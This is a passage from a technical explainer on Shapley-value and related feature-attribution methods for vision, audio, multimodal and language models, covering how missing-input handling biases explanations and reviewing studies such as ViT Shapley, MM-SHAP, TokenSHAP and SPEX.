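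Other colours cause the same problem for other objects. The mean colour of a data set is often close to grey or brown, and a grey elephant would nearly vanish against it. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of those around it, so the middle of a large black cat stays black. Blurring also leaves much of the picture in place. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) could still roughly tell what was in photographs they had blurred completely.

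A generative model can instead fill the removed region with something plausible. If the analyst removes the cat's back and keeps its head and tail, a good generator will fill in another black back. The removed patch then gets little credit, because the rest of the cat already implies it. This is conditional removal, which keeps inputs realistic but gives a part credit for what it reveals about others. The attributions also depend on the generator, since one trained on few black cats might fill in a tabby's back.

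### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term *missingness bias* for the errors that a fill causes in a model's predictions. They compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so needs a value for every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a *token*, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so an analyst can leave out a patch's token instead of filling the patch.

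The test used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Jain and colleagues removed patches in random order, most prominent first, or least prominent first. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and left out their tokens for ViT-S.

As black patches covered more of a photograph, making it look a little like a crossword, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least prominent patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, most predictions had little to do with what remained. ViT-S kept its original prediction much longer, and when that prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

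The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so about three-quarters of the weight falls on pictures with more than a quarter of their patches missing. For a network like ResNet-50, the output is least informative about the visible patches in those pictures.

Jain and colleagues measured the effect on explanations with LIME, not Shapley values, but both methods run the model on pictures with many parts missing. They explained each ResNet-50 prediction eight times, filling the missing parts with a different colour each time, and compared the patches that ranked highest. Explanations made with different colours agreed barely more than random ones. For ViT-S they agreed perfectly, but only because missing parts were left out as tokens and no fill colour was used. This agreement therefore isn't evidence that the explanations are right.

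Changing the fill to the mean colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel made little difference. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Very large patches also reduced it, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has only 16 patches of 56 by 56, so the explanation is coarse.

In a more practical test, Jain and colleagues asked whether networks that list the objects in a scene depend on the people in it. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and leaving out their tokens for ViT-S, and checked the predictions for everything else. ResNet-50's lists changed more than ViT-S's. An analyst who saw only the ResNet-50 result might conclude that the network relied on people to recognise other objects, when some of the change came from the black shapes.

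Leaving out tokens is the simplest remedy for a vision transformer, but the remaining tokens keep their positions, so the arrangement of the gaps can still affect the output. If the analyst uses superpixels, removing one means leaving out every token it touches, which removes more of the image than the analyst intended.

For a convolutional network, the remedy is retraining. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, which took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. Its predictions then held up much better, and its LIME explanations did better than random ones at picking out patches that mattered. But retraining produces a different network, so a company that wants to explain the model it already uses would get an explanation of the retrained one instead.

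### Training a model for missing patches

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) reduces this problem by training a copy of the model to imitate the original. Each layer of a transformer computes attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on every other patch. Covert and colleagues hide a patch by setting the weights given to it to zero. They train the copy on pictures with a random number of patches hidden, from none to all 196, until its class probabilities match those the original gives for the complete picture.

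The copy can't know what is behind the hidden patches, so the best it can do is predict the original's average output:

g(xₛ) = E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ]

Here f is the original network, g is the copy and xₛ is the set of visible patches. The right-hand side is the value function for conditional removal, so a perfect copy would give the conditional value of any coalition in a single run, without a generator.

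Covert and colleagues tried this on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, on X-rays of bones and joints, and on pictures of 37 breeds of cat and dog. With fewer than a quarter of the patches missing, most ways of removing them worked well. As more were removed, the predictions of networks without the extra training moved steadily away from those for the complete picture, whether the patches were hidden, set to zero or replaced by random patches from other pictures. With the training, hiding patches and setting them to zero worked about equally well, so the training seems to matter more than how the patches are removed.

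Jain and colleagues had concluded that vision transformers don't need such training, because a ViT-S trained with half its patches missing behaved much like the original. The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Jain and colleagues counted how often the top class changed, while Covert and colleagues mainly compared all the class probabilities, which can shift considerably before the top class changes. Shapley values depend on the probabilities, so comparing those is more relevant here. But the accuracy of Covert and colleagues' networks also fell faster without the training, so the different measures don't fully explain the disagreement.

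The second step makes the calculation fast. As in FastSHAP, another transformer learns to output the Shapley values of all 196 patches at once. On the ImageNet classes, Covert and colleagues compared the result, called ViT Shapley, with older methods:

| Method | Time for one picture | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.01 seconds | 0.691 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.6 seconds | 0.779 |
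| RISE, which averages the output over random masks | 8.2 seconds | 0.860 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.2 seconds | 0.930 |
| Random order | | 0.951 |

The deletion score is the average probability of the right class as patches are removed in order of their attributions. On the X-rays, ViT Shapley scored 0.307 and the best older method scored 0.537. The test somewhat favours ViT Shapley, because its probabilities come from the same trained copy that defines the Shapley values.

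ViT Shapley still has room for improvement. Covert and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on 100 pictures until its values settled, which took 30 minutes to two hours per picture. Those values scored 0.589 on the deletion test. ViT Shapley's values correlated with them at nearly 0.8 for the class being explained and nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes. Training the explainer took 0.8 days for the ImageNet classes and 2.5 days for the X-rays, so it makes sense only for someone with many pictures to explain.

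The copy also makes some findings ambiguous. ViT Shapley gave credit for "tench", a kind of fish, to the face of the man holding it, and credit for "parachute" to the sky. Covert and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies on things that merely accompany the object. They may be right, but a copy trained to guess from incomplete pictures would also learn that a man's face often accompanies a hidden tench. The face could then get credit even if it doesn't affect the original's output whenever the fish is visible, just as lifting ability got credit from a model that used only sex. To find out, someone would have to run the original on a picture of the same fish without the man.

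### Waveforms and spectrograms

Audio raises the same questions, as well as the choice of input format. An audio model may take the *waveform*, the raw series of pressure readings, or a *spectrogram*, a grid of the sound's energy at each frequency in each short stretch of time.

*Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection* (2022) applied SHAP to networks that distinguish real voices from synthetic ones, giving a value to every sample of a waveform. For one fake recording, the network used information from the whole utterance, but the values were mostly larger where somebody was speaking. They were largest around 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, so a listener could replay those moments. But a single sample is so short that the values can be read only from a plot showing where the large ones cluster.

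*Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection* (2021) applied Deep SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT and Shapley values, to a spectrogram. For one real recording, the network practically ignored the pauses. It relied mostly on frequencies below 1,500 hertz in roughly one second of speech, and the large values followed the pitch of the voice and its overtones. The spectrogram is more informative than the waveform plot because it shows which frequencies mattered as well as when. But each of these observations comes from a single utterance, so they show the kind of explanation these methods can produce but don't test whether the explanation is correct.

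A spectrogram is partly like a table, because the row for 200 hertz means the same thing in every recording, although the column for 1.2 seconds doesn't. An analyst can therefore average attributions over time and compare frequency bands across recordings, which isn't possible with the pixels of a photograph. Frequency bands are still less convenient than named columns, since a voice spreads over many of them and a deeper voice saying the same word occupies different ones. Changing cells one at a time can also produce a spectrogram that no real sound would have, because neighbouring columns usually cover overlapping stretches of audio.

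### Silence, noise or the average

The choice of fill matters for sound too. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) compared five fills on a network that detects singing in excerpts of about 1.6 seconds. They divided each excerpt into ten parts and explained the predictions with SoundLIME, a version of LIME for audio. The fills were zero, the lowest value in the data set, the lowest value in the excerpt, its average value, and random noise.

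Filling a quiet passage of a spectrogram with zeros may make it louder, because spectrograms often use a logarithmic scale on which quiet sounds can have negative values. The choice of fill changed the explanations considerably. In a first check of eight excerpts, Mishra and colleagues listed the three most influential parts under each of five fills. In seven of the excerpts, no part appeared in all five lists.

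To find out which fill worked best, they built excerpts with a known answer. Using songs for which they had separate vocal and instrumental tracks, they placed singing in three of the ten parts and instruments alone in the other seven. The network detected the singing in 656 of these excerpts. SoundLIME then had to find the three parts, using the four fills that had given stable explanations:

| Fill | Found all three | Found at least two |
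|---|---|---|
| Average value in the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Random noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |

Choosing three parts at random would find all three in about 1 per cent of excerpts and at least two in 18 per cent. All the fills were therefore useful, but the one closest to silence was clearly the worst. Filling with the average worked best, at least for this network.

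Even so, the average missed at least one singing part in two-thirds of the excerpts. Some of these misses may not be SoundLIME errors. The network was trained on complete songs, in which instruments usually accompany the voice, so the constructed excerpts differed from most of its training data. The network may also have detected the singing from only two of the three parts, in which case an accurate explanation would count as a miss. Testing fills against known answers is still the best way to choose one, but it requires labelled recordings, and a new task may need a different fill.

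Mishra and colleagues found that SoundLIME needed at least 50,000 altered copies of an excerpt to give stable results. Exact Shapley values would have needed fewer runs of the network. Ten parts have only 1,024 coalitions, so 1,024 runs would be enough with any fixed fill for the missing parts.

### Words, instruments and transcripts

Parts of equal length are simple, but they split the sounds people hear. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) divides recordings into 100-millisecond segments and scores explanations by how well they match the labelled times of sounds. It masks blocks of neighbouring segments, because a dog's bark lasts longer than 100 milliseconds and would remain audible if only one segment were masked.

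For speech, the natural parts are words. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) uses speech recognition software to find where each word starts and ends, then explains the prediction word by word. The reader gets a list of words instead of a heat map over a spectrogram. Meaning in speech also depends on *paralinguistic* features, such as pitch and speed, which describe how something is said. The method considers these features separately, because a sarcastic "great" and a sincere one are the same word. The method still depends on the recognition software, so if the software misidentifies a word or misplaces its boundary, the explanation gives a number to the wrong stretch of sound.

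Music has a different problem, because several sounds happen at once. Removing two seconds of a song removes the singer, the guitar and the drums together, so an analyst can't tell which of them mattered by dividing the song by time. The analyst can use software to separate the recording into its sources and treat each source as a feature. Removing the guitar then means mixing the song again without it. The result could exist as a real sound, so this is one of the few kinds of removal outside tables that needs no fill. But separation is imperfect, and if traces of the guitar remain in the vocal track, the vocals get some of the guitar's credit.

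Speech recognition itself is harder to explain because its output is a sequence of words, not one number. Without a segment of the recording, the system may produce a transcript with more words or fewer, and there is no obvious way to subtract one transcript from another. The usual solution is to keep the original transcript fixed and ask how probable it remains. The logarithm of its probability is a sum over its words:

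log P(transcript) = Σ log P(word t | earlier words, sound)

Each term is a single number, so each word can have its own attributions. By additivity, a segment's attributions for the separate words add up to its attribution for the whole transcript. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) takes the same approach with language models that give text answers about music, computing a Shapley value for each pair of input feature and answer token.

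The explanation becomes long, however, because ten words and 30 segments of sound give 300 attributions. Holding the transcript fixed can also hide the influence of the sound. After "thank", a system may assign "you" a high probability whatever sound follows, so the moment when the speaker says "you" gets little credit. This accurately reflects how the system arrived at the word, but it may surprise a user who wants to find the word in the recording.

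### How much the picture counts

Many newer models take several kinds of input at once, such as a photograph with a caption, and researchers often want to know how much a model uses each kind. Removing the whole photograph and measuring the loss of accuracy can mislead. Suppose a model correctly classifies a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat as a mismatch. Without the photograph, it will still output "mismatch", so its answer stays correct and the photograph seems not to matter.

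Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, avoid this by looking at the model's score instead of its accuracy. They treat the fragments of text and the patches of the image as features of one game. To remove them, they replace text with the model's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, and set pixels to zero. They then compare the sizes of the Shapley values:

share of the text = Σ|φ| over the text / Σ|φ| over all features

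Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models on tasks such as judging captions and answering questions about pictures. CLIP, which processes the image and the text separately and compares the results at the end, relied on both about equally. LXMERT relied more on images, and the versions of ALBEF relied more on text. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether such models neglect pictures or words, and these findings suggest that this varies by model.

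The share depends on how the image is divided. If the left half of a patch adds 0.2 to the score and the right half subtracts 0.2, the patch counts for 0, but the halves count for 0.4 if they are treated as two patches. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this effect by using about as many patches as there are pieces of text, usually 16. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show that 16 is the right number.

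Their estimates are also rough, because they use only 2p + 1 coalitions for p features, which is 65 for 16 patches and 16 pieces of text. With so few, a useless feature will often get a small positive or negative value by chance. These errors would normally cancel when averaged over many examples, but absolute values are never negative, so here they accumulate. Kinds of input with many useless features may therefore seem more important than they are.

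### Frames against words

Pollard and Wray extended this approach to multiple-choice questions about videos. Each feature is a whole frame or a whole word, number or punctuation mark, which a person can interpret. They black out a removed frame and replace a removed word with a space. A coalition's value is the model's score for the letter of the correct answer, before conversion into a probability.

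The calculation takes many model runs even with these large units. The study used 5,000 coalitions for each question, so testing six models on 230 questions took about 6.9 million runs. This limited the study to 50 or 60 questions from each of four data sets.

In most of the models, the video had the smallest share or close to it. The table gives the results for three of these models on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a set of videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. The accuracy columns show how each model did when Pollard and Wray removed one kind of input completely. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

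| Model | Share of video | Share of question | Share of answers | Accuracy | Without video | Without question | Without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 15% | 15% | 70% | 72% | 46% | 76% | 14% |
| LongVA | 12% | 13% | 75% | 48% | 38% | 42% | 18% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 30% | 14% | 56% | 70% | 44% | 64% | 22% |

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models make too little use of the video, and the accuracy figures partly support them. LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 answered more than 40 per cent of the questions correctly without seeing the video, so the wording of the answers must help them a good deal. LLaVA-Video did slightly better without the question, but the difference is only two questions out of 50.

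But the shares don't match the accuracy figures. In LLaVA-Video, the video and the question have the same share, yet removing the video lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, while removing the question didn't lower it at all. This is likely because the frames repeat much of the same information. A random coalition is missing about half the frames, and the rest usually still show what happened. The bird with nine body patches had the same problem. If a model needs one particular word and any one of 180 interchangeable frames, the word gets 180/181 of the credit and all the frames together get 1/181. The video's share may therefore be small because its frames are alike, even if the model uses them.

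An analyst who only wants to compare kinds of input could avoid this by treating the video, the question and the answers as three features. This requires eight coalitions instead of 5,000, and the Shapley values are exact, but they don't show which moment in the video mattered. To find that, the analyst could group similar frames into scenes, which would be a reasonable compromise as long as the groups don't hide a brief event.

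The values of single frames are hard to interpret. VideoLLaMA3 used up to 180 frames, and Pollard and Wray found that frames with nearly identical content could get very different values. They saw no strong connection between what a frame showed and whether its value was positive or negative. The values can still be useful together. Pollard and Wray cite earlier work by Price and Damen, who used Shapley values to find distracting frames and improved a model's recognition of actions by leaving them out.

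The test questions also affect the result. When Pollard and Wray added wrong answers taken from other questions, the average weight of a frame rose and that of a word in the answers fell. With ten extra answers, removing the video cut VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema by 40 per cent. The video's share therefore describes a model on a particular kind of test, and the same model may use the video more or less when given open questions.

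A stricter test would use inputs where the location of the evidence is known. *TRACE* (2026) sets up such a test for models that answer questions about recordings, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. It replaces small windows of sound with zeros and measures the change in the model's scores for "yes" and similar words. It then checks whether the large Shapley values fall within the true times of the bark and the slam or on other sounds. A mismatch could mean that the model answered without using the right evidence, but the zeros could also cause it, since a gap in a recording can resemble the start or end of a sound.

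## Text and language models

Text comes divided into words, so an analyst doesn't need software to find its parts. But a word's effect depends heavily on the words around it, and there is no agreed way to leave a word out. Many language models also write whole answers, whereas an attribution divides a single number among the inputs.

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. A common word such as "film" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "unwatchable" may be split into three. The network replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training, and combines this with information about the token's position.

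### Words, phrases and sentences

Suppose a model scores film reviews and gives favourable ones positive numbers. "Not a bad film" gets 2. Without "bad" the score is −1, without "not" it is −4, and without either it is 0. The words "a" and "film" have no effect. Adding "not" lowers the score by 1 if it comes before "bad" and raises it by 6 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 2.5. "Bad" contributes −4 or +3, which averages −0.5. Larger features give a different picture:

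| Features | Attributions |
|---|---|
| Words | "not" +2.5, "a" 0, "bad" −0.5, "film" 0 |
| Phrases | "not a bad" +2, "film" 0 |
| Whole sentence | +2 |

The interaction between "not" and "bad" is 2 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 7, more than three times the score. The Shapley value gives half of it to each word, which leaves "bad" with a small negative value. Removing "bad" lowers the score from 2 to −1, although a reader might conclude from the negative value that the score would rise.

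Kang and colleagues give a similar example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one number to each word give both "never" and "fails" positive attributions, although masking "never" turns the score negative. Their method, SPEX, reports the double negative as an interaction between the two words.

In *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, a survey of 41 methods, Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) consider single words too restrictive as features for text and recommend scoring phrases or whole sentences as well. However, larger features lose detail. For example, a single score for the film review "Not a bad film, but the ending drags" hides the criticism.

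Tokens can also be too small. If the model splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", a reader has little use for a separate number for "able". It is better to remove the three tokens together, as one feature, as with a category split into several columns.

### Ways to remove a word

Deleting "bad" from "Not a bad film" leaves "Not a film", which is good English but denies that the thing is a film at all. Other deletions leave ungrammatical text. These are the main alternatives, with ■ marking the place of the missing word:

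| Removal | Result | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Not a film | Later words move up a place, and the grammar or meaning may change |
| Mask token or unknown-word token | Not a ■ film | Positions stay the same, but the symbol has effects of its own |
| Padding, the filler added to short texts | Not a ■ film | Positions stay the same, but the filler appears in an unusual place |
| Zero embedding | Not a ■ film | Positions stay the same, but no real token has an embedding of zeros |
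| Blocked attention | Not a ■ film | Positions stay the same, and the other words can't draw on the hidden one |
| Plausible substitute | Not a good film | The grammar survives, but the substitute brings its own meaning |

*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) shows how deleting a word changes the attention weights between the remaining words. In one example sentence, "is" stands between "metric" and "amazing", and the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" is 0.07. Deleting "is" makes the two words neighbours and raises the weight to 0.12. Replacing "is" with the unknown-word token raises it only to 0.08.

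The same paper recommends the unknown-word token over the mask token. Models such as BERT learn to replace a mask token with a word that fits, so they may partly restore the missing word, which then gets too little credit. But the unknown-word token isn't neutral either. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) points out that it can make a sentence ungrammatical, just as deletion can.

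Zero embeddings suit methods that fade a word out gradually, because an embedding can be multiplied by any number. Token numbers can't be scaled this way, since a quarter of token number 500 would be token 125, an unrelated word. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) scales embeddings to train one network to find the words that matter to another. It reports that zero embeddings didn't work well in transformers that classify a text by averaging the outputs for all its tokens. Each hidden position still contributed to the average, so the mask had to be applied a second time. Otherwise, with nine words hidden in a ten-word text, nine-tenths of the average would come from blanks. Transformers that classify from a single summary token don't need the second masking.

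How much the removal method matters seems to depend on the model. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared blocked attention with random tokens in models that generate text. The two gave similar results for Mistral 7B, but random tokens made the explanations slightly less faithful to the older, smaller GPT-2. The explanation methods ranked in the same order with either kind of removal, which is reassuring for comparing methods but less so for anyone who needs an accurate score for a single word.

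*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, blocked attention and the mask token. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one choice, but it can hide a disagreement between the three methods that the user would want to know about.

### Plausible substitutes

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, object that replacing a token with zeros takes the sentence outside the training data and so gives misleading explanations. They average the model's output over words that could stand in the gap, weighted by how likely a language model thinks each one is:

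score without the word = Σ p(w | the other words) × score with w in the gap

For "Not a ■ film", suppose the language model gives "bad" a probability of 60 per cent, "good" 30 per cent and "great" 10 per cent. If the sentence scores 2 with "bad" and −3 with either of the others, the weighted average is 0, so removing "bad" lowers the score by 2. With the mask token it fell by 3. If the language model gave "bad" 90 per cent, because "not a bad film" is a common phrase, the score would fall by only 0.5. Under this method, called conditional removal, a word that can be predicted from its neighbours gets little credit even if the model being explained relies on it.

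Substitutes are slow to compute. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), averaging over them took more than ten times as long as the other kinds of removal. They can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) notes that a language model can always supply grammatical text that makes no sense for the task. The model's errors probably build up when it has to fill several gaps at once. This is a serious problem for Shapley values, because an average coalition lacks half the words, and a language model given only "a" and "film" could write almost any review.

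Removing one word at a time avoids large gaps in the text but often shows no effect. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age". The classifier still predicts "positive" with a confidence of 1.0 whichever single word the analyst removes, so no word seems to have any influence, just as no single input did for the lender's young applicant. Shapley values can do better because they also use coalitions that lack both "enormously" and "entertaining". Explaining the score before it is converted into a probability would also help, since the score can change while the rounded confidence stays at 1.0.

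### Why QII's random draw doesn't carry over

QII replaces a value with one from the same column of another row, so the column has to mean the same thing in both rows.

The third word of a sentence has no such column. If the other review is "I loved the ending", its third word is "the", and the new sentence is "Not a the film". If the other review is "Loved it", it has no third word. Drawing from the whole vocabulary always gives a word, but usually one that doesn't fit. Drawing only words that fit makes the draw depend on the rest of the sentence, and QII requires it to be independent.

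Random draws do make sense for texts with fixed slots. A loan form may have a box for the purpose of the loan, and the bank can replace one applicant's entry with another applicant's, chosen at random. The whole entry is then a single feature, like a column in a table. This can show whether the purpose influenced the decision, but not which words in the entry did.

### Using the order of the words

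Tables usually have no meaningful order of columns, but words mostly interact with words nearby. L-Shapley and C-Shapley use this fact to reduce the number of model calls. L-Shapley calculates a word's Shapley value using only the words within a fixed distance of it and treats all others as removed. With a distance of two, each calculation involves at most five words and 32 coalitions, however long the text is. C-Shapley needs fewer coalitions because it uses only unbroken runs of words.

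L-Shapley's distance has to be long enough to cover words that affect each other. In "Not a bad film", "not" and "bad" are two places apart. With a distance of one, L-Shapley never puts them in the same coalition, so it gives "not" −1 and "bad" −4, although the sentence scores +2. With a distance of two, it finds the exact values of 2.5 and −0.5. No short distance would work for "I expected to hate this film from start to finish. I was wrong."

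Other methods build groups of words instead. HEDGE, which Mosca and colleagues describe, starts with the complete text and repeatedly splits it where the interaction is weakest, scoring every piece at each level. In their illustration, "Sorry! I wish that went better" first splits into "Sorry!" and "I wish that went better". The next level separates "better" from the longer piece, and the last level separates "went", leaving "I wish that" together. The reader can see the level at which a phrase stops being positive or negative, but has to read several sets of numbers instead of one.

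SHAP's partition explainer also arranges the words in a hierarchy of groups. It computes attributions called Owen values by averaging only over orders in which the members of a group are added one after another. For four words in two pairs, grouping leaves 8 of the 24 possible orders. This reduces the number of model calls, and each group is either wholly present or wholly absent when a word outside it is tested. But the attributions depend on the groups, so two analysts who divide the same sentence differently can get different numbers for the same word.

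### One number from a written answer

A classifier already outputs a score, but a model that writes an answer outputs a string of tokens. The analyst has to turn that string into one number before dividing it among the inputs, and the choice of number determines what the attribution explains.

If the answer is one word, the analyst can use its probability as the output to explain. For a true-or-false question, Kang and colleagues used the log probability of "True" minus that of "False", so changes that affect both equally cancel out.

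For longer answers, Kang and colleagues kept the original answer fixed and measured how likely the model was to write it from the altered input. This is the method described earlier for speech transcripts, except that it averages over tokens instead of summing. The measure is repeatable and doesn't require the model to write anything new. However, the probability of the original answer can fall sharply when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, for example if the model answers "Paris" to the full question and would say "In Paris" after one word is removed. Kang and colleagues asked for answers that were as short as possible, which leaves less room for such differences.

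The analyst can also have the model write a new answer for each coalition and compare it with the original. This works even if the model's owner reveals no probabilities, but the result depends on how similarity is measured. If the measure only counts shared words, "The loan is approved" and "The loan is not approved" have a cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical, while "Yes" and "Correct" have a similarity of 0. A word that reverses the decision could therefore get less credit than one that only changes the phrasing. Embedding-based measures can score "Yes" and "Correct" as similar, but they add another model whose errors affect the attributions.

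### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes tokens from the prompt, has the model answer what is left, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original by the words they share, giving more weight to rarer words. It always tests the prompts that lack exactly one token and adds a random sample of others. A token's attribution is the average similarity to the original answer when the prompt includes the token, minus the average when it doesn't.

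The difference between the averages estimates the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value as the method's name suggests, because the comparison gives all random coalitions the same weight. The method also rescales the results, so they no longer add up to a difference in output.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from a public collection. A good method should give these words less importance than the real ones. The table shows the difference in average importance between real and inserted words:

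| Method | Difference |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.017 |
| Asking Llama 3 to rate the words | 0.019 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 |

TokenSHAP did best, but random scores produced a difference of 0.017 between real and inserted words, about half as large as TokenSHAP's. That difference should be close to 0, because random scores can't distinguish real words from inserted ones. Horovicz and Goldshmidt also didn't compare TokenSHAP with LIME, Kernel SHAP or any gradient-based method. And an inserted word may change the answer, in which case a low score for it would be a mistake.

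In another test, they compared estimates from samples of different sizes with the values calculated from all coalitions. The estimates were more accurate than those from one-token deletions only when the sample included about 40 per cent of all coalitions. For a prompt of 20 tokens, that requires roughly 420,000 answers from the model. The method is therefore practical for long prompts only if the features are phrases or sentences, or if the rough estimate from one-token deletions is good enough.

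### SPEX on longer texts

SPEX searches for a small number of large interactions and can handle much longer inputs. Kang and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In one, a small BERT-type model classified film reviews. In the others, a Llama 3 model answered questions from DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic over a passage, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The features were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced it with the unknown-word token.

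Each explanation gives a formula that predicts the model's output for any coalition. Kang and colleagues checked these predictions on 10,000 random coalitions per text and summarised them as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average output)

A perfect formula scores 1, and one that always predicts the average output scores 0. These are some of the results:

| Task | Length | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
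|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX did best in every row, using about 16,000 model calls for the shortest texts and 43,000 for the longest. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, its formulas had 82 terms on average, far fewer than one per word. Most of the words, and nearly all their possible combinations, therefore made little difference.

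The negative scores for Shapley values are partly a result of the test. The values have to add up to the output for the complete text, but they don't have to predict the output for a random half of it. Even exact Shapley values can fail the test. In the sickness game, they predict 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four coalitions, but the real scores are 0, 5, 5 and 2, which gives an R² of about −0.8. Estimation errors in longer texts probably make the results worse.

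The random coalitions also leave texts unlike anything a user would write. In a 1,000-word review, nearly all of them hide between 450 and 550 words. A formula that predicts the model's behaviour on such fragments may not describe how the model responds when one or two words change.

HotpotQA allows a more practical check because people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than the other interaction methods tested. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. A user checking the answer could read only those three.

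### ProxySPEX: fewer calls

ProxySPEX, which trains decision trees to imitate the model, needs far fewer calls than SPEX. Butler and colleagues set the number at 2 to 8 times n log₂ n for n features. For 100 sentences, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 calls, compared with 31,488 for SPEX in the tests above.

They compared ProxySPEX with the lasso, which gives each feature one number and sets many of them to zero. They chose the lasso because Shapley values had done so badly on R². Across film reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and a task with captioned images, ProxySPEX's predictions were on average roughly 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than the lasso's. As the number of calls grew, the lasso stopped improving but ProxySPEX didn't, as one would expect if the part the lasso misses consists of interactions. With the same number of calls, SPEX usually did worse than the lasso at finding the features whose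 removal changed the output most. ProxySPEX did better than both.

About 200 terms were enough for the film reviews and the captioned images. A computer can easily process that many, but they are a lot for a person to read, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single numbers.

### A trolley that is no danger to anyone

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In a variation on the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people tied to the track, and the model has to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. The prompt ends with a remark that pulling the lever may strain you, because you haven't stretched. The right answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time.

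Shapley values showed that the two appearances of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction between four words: both appearances of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that this combination is reminiscent of the original puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves five people, and that the model may have learned that version too well.

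A smaller Llama model did about as badly, with 11.8 per cent correct, but for different reasons. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, and when Kang and colleagues removed that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent. This effect would have been hard to guess without the attribution, because the sentence should only have made the right answer easier to find. The improvement is good evidence that the sentence caused errors, because the model was run on a readable text instead of one full of gaps.

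### Long contexts, random answers and written reasoning

Many current models accept texts far longer than 2,000 words. For a 20,000-word report, permutation sampling with 100 orders would take 2 million calls, each on a text of up to 20,000 words. If the report has 200 paragraphs, treating each as one feature reduces the number of calls to 20,100. Kang and colleagues describe earlier methods that start with paragraphs and then divide them into sentences or words.

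Starting with large parts of a text saves time but can miss influential passages. If one sentence in a paragraph raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount, the paragraph's total is zero and the analyst may never score its sentences separately. Paragraphs that state the same fact also share the credit for it, as copies of a DNA motif do, so each can look unimportant.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. If a model says "yes" 70 per cent of the time, an estimate of that rate from 100 answers has a typical error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to show whether removing a word changed the rate by 3 points. Shapley values need thousands of such comparisons. Using the model's probability of giving a fixed answer avoids this noise, but the attribution then explains only that answer, so the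 user should also be told if the model would often have given a different one.

An attribution can also understate the prompt's role when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose the prompt says that a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, and the model writes "12 × 8 = 96" and then answers "96". If the analyst removes "8" from the prompt but keeps the reasoning, the answer hardly changes, because the model can copy it from the reasoning. The prompt then gets almost no credit, although the model used it to work out the answer.

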